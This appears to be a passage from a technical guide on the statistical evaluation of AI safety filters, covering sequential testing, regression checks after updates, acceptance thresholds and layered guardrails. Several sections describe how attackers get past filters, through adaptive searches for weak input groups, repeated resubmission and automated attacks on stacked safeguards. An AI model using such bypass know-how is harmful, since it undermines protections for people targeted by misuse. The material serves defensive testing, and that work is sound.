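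Pilditch argues that testing can stop at any time because Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and the prior assumptions. This principle doesn't guarantee an error rate over many tests. In one simulation, ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The guarantee from an e-value seems more useful for deciding whether to accept a filter.

### Searching for weak spots

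Testers often choose the next input after seeing the last result. If a filter misses a request written as a poem, the tester will probably try more poems. The miss rate over all the runs is then a poor estimate of the miss rate for ordinary harmful requests, because the sample contains too many poems.

Zhou and colleagues show that such a search can still test a different claim, that the system performs well enough on every sizeable group of inputs. The auditor chooses a group, takes a random input from it, bets on a failure, and carries the winnings into the next bet. If the claim is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, whichever group the auditor picks. If the winnings reach $20, the auditor can conclude that at least one group is below the required standard, with a 5% error rate for the whole search.

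In one experiment, an automatic auditor tested a language model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The required standard was 83% agreement with human readers. The model reached 88% overall, but individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones. The most successful betting method adjusted its bets as it learned and held back part of its stake in case finding a weak group took a while. In a separate experiment with science questions, an auditor needed only 15 to 25 cases when it was given the fault's location in advance.

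This method also works well for finding a filter's weak spots. Suppose the claim is that a filter misses at most 1% of every kind of attack, and a tester suspects that it misses 30% of the poems. The matching bet multiplies the money by 30 after a miss and by 0.71 after a block. One miss in the first two runs brings the money to at least $20.

Clearing a filter is much harder than failing one. To clear one, Zhou and colleagues test the opposite claim, that the auditor's search will eventually find a weak group. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has used up a number of cases fixed in advance. Even then, the result applies only to that auditor's search, so a filter may pass because the search was poor. In their experiments, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often cleared systems that did have a weak group.

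### Saving labels

Testers can choose inputs adaptively and still estimate an average if they know the probability of picking each one. *CELEUS* (2026) does this with a large pool of unlabelled inputs. A smaller model first guesses how likely each of the tested model's answers is to be wrong. The method then picks inputs at random, favouring those where the guess is uncertain, and obtains the correct label for each. It divides the error in the guess by the probability of picking that input, so that inputs more likely to be picked don't count too much. It then uses the corrected results to build a confidence sequence.

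On three sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard e-value method to get an interval 5 points wide. On one set, with a pool of 68,221 inputs, it used 3,156 labels, while the standard method used 6,889. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, also chose inputs adaptively, but in a simulation its 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

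The method reduces the number of labels needed, but it still requires running the tested model on every input in the pool. This could suit a filter, since running it on a million real requests costs little compared with paying people to label them. The method assumes that each input has one fixed result, which is false for a filter whose verdicts vary. A tester could get around this by recording one verdict for every input before labelling starts.

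Precision is a bigger obstacle because, to apply the result to inputs outside the pool, the method widens the interval by an amount that depends on the pool's size. With a pool of 68,221, this adds about 0.6 points on each side, more than half of a 1% miss rate. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take a pool of about 2.2 million. A tester who only needs the miss rate within the pool can skip this step.

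Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always save labels. Hsu and Shekhar compared several methods and found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes gave narrower intervals than the more elaborate rules.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing tool for AI agents that reports "inconclusive" when the evidence is too weak for a pass or a fail. The tool compares a Wilson interval for the pass rate with a threshold. With an 85% threshold, an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs gets an inconclusive result after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

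The third outcome is just as useful for a filter, because with it testers don't have to treat a small test as proof of success or failure. But a Wilson interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance, so it isn't valid if a tester checks it after 50, 100 and 200 runs and stops at the first pass.

The tool also offers Wald's test, which reduced the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22. The experiments comprised 7,605 runs with five models and cost $227. The agents succeeded on every run in the comparison, so Wald's test stopped after the same number of runs each time. The 78% is therefore just the difference between 100 and the smallest number of successful runs that the test accepts. Because no agent's pass rate fell, the comparison couldn't show whether the shorter test would catch a real decline.

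The figure of 22 runs doesn't apply to a filter with rare misses. Bhardwaj's worked example tests for a drop in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, for which Wald's test needs about 20 clean runs. For a drop from 99% to 97%, as in the example above, the test needs at least 145.

Bhardwaj also found that comparing other features of an agent's behaviour, such as tool use and output length, revealed changes that the pass rate didn't. A filter that writes only "safe" or "unsafe" has few such features to compare, though comparing its scores might also reveal such changes.

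### When the guarantees fail

Both Wald's test and the betting method described above assume that each run has the same chance of a miss, regardless of earlier results. Repeated inputs break this assumption, as they do in a fixed-size test. Suppose a filter always allows the same 3% of harmful inputs, and a tester runs each input ten times before moving on. The first 145 runs cover only 15 inputs, so Wald's test would accept the filter at least 63% of the time (0.97^15) instead of 5%. The tester should therefore use each input once, and only one input from each family of rewordings.

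The order of the inputs matters too. Many test files start with easy cases or group the inputs by category. If the 30 inputs that a filter always misses come at the end of a file of 1,000, the test will accept the filter after 145 runs, before reaching any of them. Pilditch recommends shuffling the inputs as a precaution and notes that the testing software used with optstop doesn't do this by default.

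Even a shuffled test may stop before it has tried enough inputs from each category of harm. With ten equally common categories, 145 runs include only about 15 inputs from each. A tester who wants a conclusion about every category needs a separate test for each one. The Bonferroni correction for running ten tests raises the winnings needed in each from $20 to $200, which takes 260 clean runs per category.

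The service may also change during a test. If the provider replaces the filter after 140 clean runs, the new version needs only five more blocks to be accepted. Even if it misses 3% of harmful inputs, it has an 86% chance of getting them. The tester should record the version on every run and start again from $1 if it changes. Finding out whether the new version is worse calls for a separate, direct comparison.

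Traffic can have a similar effect without any change to the software. A test of 145 runs might finish within a minute and sample only one level of traffic. Spreading the runs over several days avoids this, but then stopping early saves computing costs rather than time.

Bhardwaj lists cached responses and model updates among the threats to such tests, and suggests varying the temperature and random seed between runs to reduce the effect of caching. For a filter, bypassing the cache and keeping the product's settings is better, because varying the temperature would mix results from several configurations.

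## How can one tell whether an update has made the filter worse?

Testers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and count how many verdicts changed in each direction. Even an unchanged filter gives some different verdicts on a second run, so differences alone are weak evidence that the update made it worse. They suggest a worse filter if the inputs that only the old version caught clearly outnumber those that only the new version caught.

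### Running the old version against itself

A filter whose verdicts vary can't be tested the way developers often test software, by saving a program's output and treating any difference after an update as a possible fault. Suppose a filter always blocks 925 of 1,000 harmful inputs, never blocks 25, and blocks the other 50 on half of all runs. If the team reruns the unchanged filter, about 25 of the 1,000 verdicts will differ from the saved ones, and 12 or 13 of those will look like new misses.

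The team should therefore run the old version twice and use the rate at which its verdicts change between runs as a baseline. In this example, two runs of the old version usually differ on 18 to 32 inputs, so a difference of 27 between the old and new versions is no sign of a change, but a difference of 60 would be. The runs should alternate between the two versions, as in a comparison of paraphrases.

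Even at temperature zero, some of a model's answers can change between runs without an update. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice on 25,282 benchmark questions. About 1.3% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Switching to different hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8% of the answers.

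A high rate of change doesn't show a model got worse, either. Kübler and colleagues tested two ways of making the model cheaper to run by storing some of its numbers in 8 bits. One changed 8.7% of the results but left accuracy the same. The other changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the inputs on which the two versions disagree. Let b be the number of harmful inputs that only the new version misses, and c the number that only the old version misses. If the two versions have the same miss rate, each harmful input on which they disagree is equally likely to fall in either group.

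Suppose the new version misses 40 inputs that the old one caught and catches 20 that the old one missed. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 in 60 fair coin tosses is about 0.01, so this is fairly strong evidence that the filter got worse. If the old version caught 95% of 1,000 inputs, the share caught fell only to 93%. A test that ignored the fact that both versions were run on the same inputs would give a p-value of about 0.06.

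The team should apply the test separately to harmful and harmless inputs, because a drop in false alarms can offset a rise in missed harmful inputs in a combined error count.

Random changes in verdicts make a real decline harder to detect. If the versions disagree on 2.5% of inputs, a test needs about 1,500 harmful inputs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise in the miss rate, and about 6,200 for a half-point rise. Repeated runs average out the randomness. For the example filter, the difference between two runs of the same version has a standard error of 0.5 points, which falls to 0.16 if the team runs each version ten times per input. McNemar's test requires one verdict per version on each input, so Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for results that aren't simply right or wrong.

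An update may also damage only one category. Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine results from several benchmarks, which would work equally well for categories of harm. The first and simplest adds up all the changes and is best at detecting a small decline everywhere. The second takes the category with the most significant decline and calculates how often chance would produce one as large. The third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from all the categories. For one compressed model, the first method gave a p-value of 0.21 and the second gave 0.014. A team that raises a warning whenever any of the three p-values is below 0.05 could raise a false one up to 15% of the time when nothing has changed.

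### Showing that the new version is no worse

A result of "no significant difference" from McNemar's test doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. A non-inferiority test instead requires the team to show that any increase in the miss rate is smaller than a margin it chose in advance. For n harmful inputs, the upper 95% limit on the increase is approximately

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

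The new version passes if this limit is below the margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point:

| Inputs | Newly missed | Newly caught | p-value from McNemar's test | Upper limit on the increase | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 3 | 0.51 | 4.0 points | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 0.6 points | Yes |
| 10,000 | 120 | 80 | 0.006 | 0.6 points | Yes |

The test with 200 inputs shows no significant difference, but the miss rate could have risen by four percentage points. The test with 10,000 inputs shows that the new version is almost certainly worse, but by less than the team said it would accept.

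The choice of margin matters a lot when misses are rare. If the old version misses 1% of harmful inputs, a margin of one percentage point allows the miss rate to double. Small losses can also add up across updates. Five updates that each raise the miss rate by half a point may each pass a comparison with the previous version, but together they raise it by 2.5 points. Comparing every new version with one fixed reference version prevents this.

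Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, used a similar rule to decide whether to accept updates. They left an existing filter, Llama Guard 3, unchanged and added a small layer that corrects verdicts likely to be wrong. When simulated traffic introduced a new category of harm, they retrained the layer. They accepted an update if the share of unsafe items caught fell by no more than five percentage points and the share of safe items blocked rose by no more than five.

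They accepted an update in 79 of 100 cases. Compared with the layer before retraining, the share of unsafe items caught rose in 44 of the 79, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The share of safe items blocked rose in 25, always by less than one percentage point. So most accepted updates helped or did no harm, but they probably look slightly better than they were, because they were measured on the same test items used to decide which updates to accept.

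The rule also compared the measured rates with the tolerance without allowing for chance. Each test had 300 items, and the share of unsafe items caught had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. With a standard error of 5, an update that lowered the true share by 10 points would be accepted about 16% of the time, and one that left it unchanged would be rejected just as often. Sandoval and Topcu found one such rejection, a repair that failed on 300 items but passed on a larger set of 2,820.

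### Finding the inputs that changed

To learn whether an update changed the verdicts on a particular input, a tester must run both versions on it many times. If the old version blocks a request on all 20 runs, the new one must block it on 15 or fewer for a one-sided Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. Testing 1,000 inputs this way would take 40,000 runs, and the Bonferroni correction would lower the limit to 8 of 20, so the test would detect only very large changes.

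A plan that needs fewer runs is to run both versions once on every input, then run each version 20 more times on the inputs whose verdicts differed. With 60 such inputs, the correction is milder, and 11 blocks or fewer are enough. The tester must leave the original verdicts out of the second count because they were used to choose the inputs. This plan can miss changes, however. If an input's block probability falls from 1 to 0.6, a single run of each version has only a 40% chance of producing different verdicts.

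Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran old and new versions of two small language models ten times on each of 2,000 exam questions. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but the newer version was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. For the other model, Cacioli also compared single answers from each version at temperature zero. That comparison missed 42% of the questions on which the model had reliably changed, and 25% of the questions it flagged showed no reliable change.

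These percentages are rough, because the definition of a reliable change was too loose for unstable questions. Cacioli used one average margin of error for all questions, so a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as reliable. A question that both versions answer correctly half the time would show a difference that large by chance in about 50% of comparisons. But chance can't explain most of the changes in Qwen, where questions that reliably changed typically gained or lost nine correct answers out of ten.

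### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct results that become wrong. In the example with 40 new misses, it is 40/950, or 4.2%. Two runs of the unchanged filter would give about 1.3%, so this rate also needs to be compared with a baseline.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured negative flips by asking five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now long out of date, to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, a task close to a filter's. Treating each pair of versions as an update, they found that 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. On one set of discussions, 90% of these new errors were on toxic texts, although only 42.5% of the texts were toxic. For a filter, those errors would be misses. One update lowered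 accuracy by 9.6 points with a simple instruction but raised it when the instruction included examples, so a team may need to revise its instructions after an update.

Knowing in advance which inputs are likely to flip would save work. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping inputs that give the same result every time, since these rarely change. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness and found 5,604 that were always right or always wrong. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused. But Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of their negative flips occurred on texts where repeated runs had shown no uncertainty. The results probably differ because compression changes a model slightly, while a new version can behave quite differently. Dropping stable inputs therefore seems reasonable for testing compression but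 risky for testing a new model, which might start allowing a request that the old one always blocked.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested possible warning signs of negative flips in six pairs of model versions, such as the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had shifted from the old model's. No measure was best for every task or every update. On multiple-choice questions, the task most like a filter's, the new model's confidence worked best. When the old model's answer was known to be right, a randomly chosen negative flip looked riskier than another randomly chosen question 82% to 85% of the time on the main set. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

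Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly improved overall accuracy in only one of the three examples they highlight, by 1.8 points. It didn't help more because the old model got some of these questions wrong when the new one would have got them right. None of their tasks involved a safety filter, and they took one answer per question, so some of the flips may be numerical noise.

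### Problems that a higher score can hide

An updated model can score better on ordinary inputs yet become more sensitive to trivial changes in them. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that checks metamorphic relations on two versions of a text classifier. Using only original texts that both versions classify correctly, the tool compares how often each version keeps its answer, or changes it as expected, when the text changes. In tests of three updates on nine combinations of dataset and relations, it flagged 16 declines across 27 reports and treated 11 as serious enough to block the release.

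In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of texts whose answer stayed the same after spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. All 16 declines involved superficial edits like this. The count of 11 depends on the threshold and severity levels that the developers chose, and doesn't show that the declines would have harmed users. For a filter with random verdicts, the threshold would also have to allow for how often the verdict changes when the input stays the same.

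A change in the test program can look like a change in the model. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 506 tests of a video model under four configurations and recorded how many of the four the model passed. Fixing a fault in the test program moved the accuracy by 0.2 points but changed the results of 11 tests. Another revision raised the accuracy by 2.6 points and changed 214 results, of which 114 got worse. In 43 of the 114, the majority verdict stayed the same, so a check of majority verdicts would have missed them. The number of correct majority verdicts fell from 228 to 226, and the accuracy rose only because more tests ended in a two–two tie, which the calculation left out.

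A filter's developer could test each request alone, inside a long document, and under each number format the servers use. If the test program changes, the developer needs to rerun the old filter with the new program before comparing the old and new filters.

Updating the main model can also make an unchanged filter worse. Some filters, called probes, are simple classifiers that read the main model's internal state. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold so that it blocked 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the main model without changing the probe. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

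A common quality measure, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, barely changed in any of these cases. If every score rises by the same amount, this probability stays the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the fixed threshold. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold to the score that only 1% of them reached. This restored the false-alarm rate without new labels. The miss rate may still differ from before, so the team has to measure it on harmful prompts.

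### Unannounced changes

A company that rents its filter's model from a provider may not know that the provider has updated it. Infrastructure faults can also make the filter worse without the company knowing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that bugs at Anthropic in 2025 worsened Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

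*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 online model services for more than four months by sending each one the letter "x" every hour. The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its most likely next words and used a permutation test to separate lasting shifts from ordinary noise. They found 37 likely changes on 29 services, and the providers had not disclosed most of these changes. Monitoring one service this way would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace reveal these probabilities.

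The 2026 method needs only the model's output. It looks for short inputs on which the model's top two words are almost tied, by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. Even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie, so these inputs detect changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier output-only methods. They don't show whether the filter got better or worse, and a harmless change of hardware could also set off a warning. A cheap check like this is most useful for deciding when to run a full comparison.

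The team can detect a decline in the verdicts themselves by rerunning a fixed set of labelled inputs on a schedule. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used a similar method with more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and found that models' refusals changed over time. Because a provider may withdraw the old version without warning, the team should save the results of many runs per input as a baseline while that version is still available.

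### Detecting small shifts

A small decline in the filter's performance may not be visible in any one day's results. The example filter misses an average of 50 of the 1,000 inputs per day, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If an update raises that average to 53.5, most days' results will still look normal.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up such small excesses. Each day, the team subtracts 51.75 (the normal average plus half a standard deviation) from that day's misses and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the team resets it to zero. Four days with 54, 55, 51 and 56 misses would give totals of 2.25, 5.5, 4.75 and 9. The chart gives a warning when the total exceeds about 17.7, or five standard deviations.

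| Rule | Average time to detect a rise from 50 to 53.5 misses | Average time between mistaken warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Warn after any day with more than 60 misses | about 44 days | about 2 years |
| CUSUM | about 10 days | about 2.5 years |

These times assume that the results on different days are independent. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead combines a fixed set of prompts with e-values, which let monitoring continue without a planned end.

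A fixed set of inputs can't show that users have started sending something new. The filter's block rate on real traffic may not show it either, because harmful requests that the filter allows aren't counted in it. Sandoval and Topcu trained their correction layer to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong, and monitored those estimates without labels. When they gradually added a new category of harm to the traffic, the monitor gave a warning in all 100 trials, typically when the new category made up about 11.5% of incoming items. It also gave a warning in 14 of 90 trials with no new category. After the team had updated the layer for several new categories in a row, the monitor twice failed to detect the next one.

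### Using the same tests to improve the filter

A test set becomes a less reliable measure when a team uses its results to choose between versions of the filter, though rerunning it doesn't by itself cause this. Suppose a team tries ten sets of instructions that all have a true pass rate of 95% but fail on different inputs. The best of the ten will score about 96% on 1,000 inputs by luck. If the team keeps that one and repeats the process, the measured rate will keep rising even if the filter never improves.

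Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, deals with this by keeping two sets of tasks for improving AI agents. Zhang uses results on the development set to decide whether to accept each new version, giving special weight to tasks the agent used to pass and now fails. Work stops when improvements become rare or appear on fewer and fewer tasks. The other set is used only once, to test the final version. A regularly updated filter needs a new final set from time to time, because a team that adjusts the filter after seeing the final result has started to tune it to that set too.

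## What pass rate justifies deployment?

A developer can work out the pass rate a filter needs from how many harmful requests the product receives and how many the developer can tolerate letting through. Blocking 98% of harmful requests may be enough for a filter that catches insults, but a filter that has to stop help with weapons needs a much higher rate. The developer also has to limit how many harmless requests the filter blocks, and account for people who resubmit a blocked request until it gets through.

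### From tolerable harm to a miss rate

Suppose a product receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter misses 2% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Requests a day | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | 49,995 | 9,949,005 |

Only 980 of the 50,975 blocks (1.9%) are correct. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct blocks. If a wave of attacks raised the harmful share to 1 in 1,000, about 16% of blocks would be correct, and the filter would allow 200 harmful requests a day instead of 20.

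With N requests a day, a harmful share of h and a miss rate of m, the filter allows N × h × m harmful requests a day. If the developer can tolerate at most D of them, the miss rate must satisfy

m ≤ D / (N × h).

The tolerable number depends on how severe the harm is, so each kind of request needs its own calculation. The tolerances below are invented, and choosing them requires a judgment about harm that testing can't provide.

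| Kind of request | Number a day | Tolerable number allowed | Highest acceptable miss rate | Inputs a clean test needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 900 | 90 a day | 10% | 29 |
| Help with fraud | 99 | about 1 a day | 1% | 299 |
| Help with a weapon that could kill thousands | 1 | 1 in ten years | 0.027% | about 10,900 |

The last column gives the number of different harmful inputs the filter would have to block, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. An overall pass rate depends very little on how the filter handles the requests in the third row, because they make up only a thousandth of the harmful ones.

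If the product grows tenfold, tolerating the same number of misses requires miss rates ten times lower. A developer could argue that the tolerable number should grow too, since the benefits grow with use. That seems reasonable for insults, but not for failures that would be disastrous even once.

The harmful share, h, is hard to measure because nobody sees the requests that the filter misses. In the example, reviewers who read 1,000 blocked requests would find about 19 harmful ones. From that, they would estimate about 1,000 harmful requests a day, with a 95% interval from roughly 630 to 1,530. The estimate assumes that the filter misses the same share of harmful requests in real use as in testing.

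### When people try again

The figure of 20 a day assumes that each person tries once. Suppose 1,000 people each have one harmful request and submit it up to ten times until it gets through. If the filter misses each harmful text on 2% of runs, 183 people will succeed. If it always misses the same 2% of texts and blocks the rest, only 20 will. To limit the first kind of filter to 20 successful attackers, the developer would have to cut its miss rate per run to 0.2%.

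Limiting retries is another option. If the product suspends an account after three blocks, each person gets at most three attempts, and 59 people succeed instead of 183. But a harmless user who sends 200 requests would have about an 8% chance of losing their account to three false alarms, if false alarms happen at random.

### Who bears each kind of error

A miss mostly harms people who may never have used the product, such as fraud victims, while a false alarm harms a user with a legitimate request. The developer bears some of the harm from both errors, through lost customers or legal claims. But it also chooses the balance between them, and its own losses may be a poor guide to the harm others suffer.

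Compared with no filter, the example filter stops 980 harmful requests a day and blocks 49,995 harmless ones, or about 51 false alarms for each harmful request stopped. It is therefore worth using if letting a harmful request through is more than 51 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A stricter setting should be compared with the current one. Suppose a lower threshold halves the miss rate to 1% but doubles the false-alarm rate to 1%. It would stop 10 more harmful requests a day and block about 50,000 more harmless ones, so it is worth using only if letting a harmful request through is more than about 5,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

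Anthropic made this kind of judgment when it blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch. It thought misuse could be catastrophic, and it weighed the broad filter against delaying the release for everyone by weeks or months. Even after a later update, queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so the remaining restrictions mostly affect professional researchers. Anthropic says it is working on vetted access for them.

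This example also shows why an average false-alarm rate isn't enough. A filter with a 0.5% rate over all traffic could still block nearly all of a biologist's questions. A product that answers blocked questions with a weaker model can justify more false alarms than one that refuses them, because a weaker answer hurts the user less than a refusal.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that blocking more isn't automatically the safe choice, because a filter could withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs. They present this as a possibility to assess, not something they observed.

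### An acceptance rule in three parts

A developer can turn these judgments into a rule that requires the filter to meet three kinds of limit. The first caps the average miss rate in each category of harm, using the calculation above. The second caps the miss rate on each critical input, a particular request that the filter must not allow. The third caps false alarms.

Each limit applies to the upper end of a confidence interval rather than to the measured rate, so a filter is unlikely to pass a small test by luck. The table shows hypothetical results for one filter, with one-sided 95% confidence bounds.

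| What the rule limits | Test result | Upper limit | Allowed | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate, insults | 15 misses on 300 inputs | 7.6% | 10% | Yes |
| Average miss rate, fraud | 2 misses on 1,000 inputs | 0.6% | 1% | Yes |
| Miss rate on each of 60 critical inputs | 1 miss in 59 runs of one input, none on the others | 7.8% for that input | 5% | No |
| False-alarm rate in ordinary traffic | 35 blocks on 10,000 harmless requests | 0.46% | 0.5% | Yes |

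This filter has good averages but fails because of one input. The developer could add similar limits for harmless requests about medicine or security, where false alarms are most common.

Because the filter must meet every limit to pass, the developer doesn't need to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. If the filter's true miss rate on any one critical input is 5% or more, its chance of 59 clean runs on that input, and therefore of passing overall, is at most 5%. The developer needs the Bonferroni correction only to declare particular inputs safe regardless of the results on the others.

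Good filters often fail a test that allows no misses. A filter that misses each of the 60 inputs once in 1,000 runs is well within the limit, but it has only a 3% chance of completing all 3,540 runs without a miss. Allowing one miss in 93 runs of each input raises that chance to about 79% and gives the same protection against accepting a poor filter, but it requires 5,580 runs.

The limit on the miss rate for a critical input should also account for retries. If a sender gets three attempts and the developer will tolerate a 5% chance that at least one gets past the filter, the miss rate per run has to be below 1.7%.

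The weapons category is missing from the table because few developers could collect 10,900 independent weapons requests. A developer could still test fewer and include the worst of them among the critical inputs, but the result wouldn't show that the average miss rate is below 0.027%.

### Thresholds that developers have published

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes an automatic check with fixed thresholds for each new version of a marketing assistant built from several AI agents. The check approves a version only if it passes at least 95% of its safety tests and meets four other requirements, such as a limit on response time. It rejects any version with a safety pass rate below 66.5%. Engineers decide whether a version goes ahead if its safety pass rate is between the two figures.

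Maiorano describes 95% as "near-zero tolerance" for failures of the safety filter and says the remaining 5% leaves room for borderline requests. For healthcare, Maiorano suggests at least 99%, but doesn't derive either figure from the number of harmful requests or the damage they could do. In the example product, a 5% miss rate would let 50 harmful requests through a day. If the uncertain cases really are borderline, it would make more sense to report them separately than to allow the filter to fail on any 5% of the tests.

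The study also gives little evidence that this threshold catches unsafe versions. In 38 test sessions over four weeks, the safety pass rate never fell below 96%, and dropping the safety requirement would not have changed any decision. The published pseudocode runs each test once. No session had more than 133 tests, and only some of those were safety tests. Even with 100 safety tests, a pass rate of 97% has a 95% confidence interval from 91.5% to 99.0%, so the true rate could be below the threshold.

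Anthropic has described its choices mostly in words or as relative changes. At launch, it said it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions rather than requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. If every session had ten requests, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per request would by itself affect about 5% of sessions.

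For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless uses. Anthropic also reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Unlike a pass rate, this standard depends on how hard people have looked for a jailbreak. The August announcement of the 85% cut in biology diversions gives neither a miss rate nor a threshold for accepting the new filter, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the change reduced protection, or by how much.

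### Forecasting rare misses

A tester who can't sample enough inputs to see the worst failures can try to forecast them. Jones and colleagues developed a method for harmful replies from language models. They convert each query's probability, p, of producing a harmful reply into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the theory of extreme values suggests that for high scores

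ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The level that one query in n exceeds is where S(ψ) = 1/n.

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by the same factor. If the line gives a highest probability p of 0.1% for 100 queries and 1% for 1,000, then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and each further tenfold increase in queries reduces what remains by a third.

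| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries rather than to the highest ones, were too low 72% of the time.

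A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a forecast that accurate can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred. The range is a bigger limitation. The larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue beyond that, but they haven't tested it. Forecasting a day of 10 million requests from a test of 1,000 inputs would mean extending the line to 10,000 times the size of the test, unless the forecast concerned only the harmful requests.

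Most of the experiments also used a stand-in for harm: the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling replies. In a smaller experiment that did sample replies, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether any query's probability would exceed 50%.

The same approach could work for a filter, with p as the probability of missing a harmful input, though a reasoning filter would need to be run many times on each input. The method is of little use once the test includes an input that the filter always misses, because the highest probability is then already 100% and the tester needs to know how common such inputs are. The forecast also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test inputs and that senders don't adapt to the filter.

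### Several filters in series

Many products use more than one filter and allow a request only if none of them blocks it. If two filters have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss a harmful request is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The miss rates simply multiply only if ρ is zero. For two filters that each miss 2% of the 1,000 harmful requests a day:

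| Correlation between errors | Both filters miss | Harmful requests allowed a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.43% | about 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | about 10 |
| 1 | 2% | 20 |

Even a modest correlation of 0.2 lets through more than ten times as many requests as multiplication predicts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much protection a combination of safeguards gives. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open model, and used automated attackers to try to get harmful replies to 100 requests. The attackers had information about which safeguards were in place. They succeeded on 2.3% of attempts against all seven safeguards together and on 3% against the strongest one alone, a guard model. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the other six may have added no protection.

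Without the guard model, the attackers succeeded 57% of the time against the remaining six. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so combining them helped. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, only 47% of the requests got past every one, so even a prediction of the attack success rate that accounts for overlapping failures was too low. One likely reason is that some safeguards change the text or the way the main model generates its reply, so the others receive different input than they did when tested alone.

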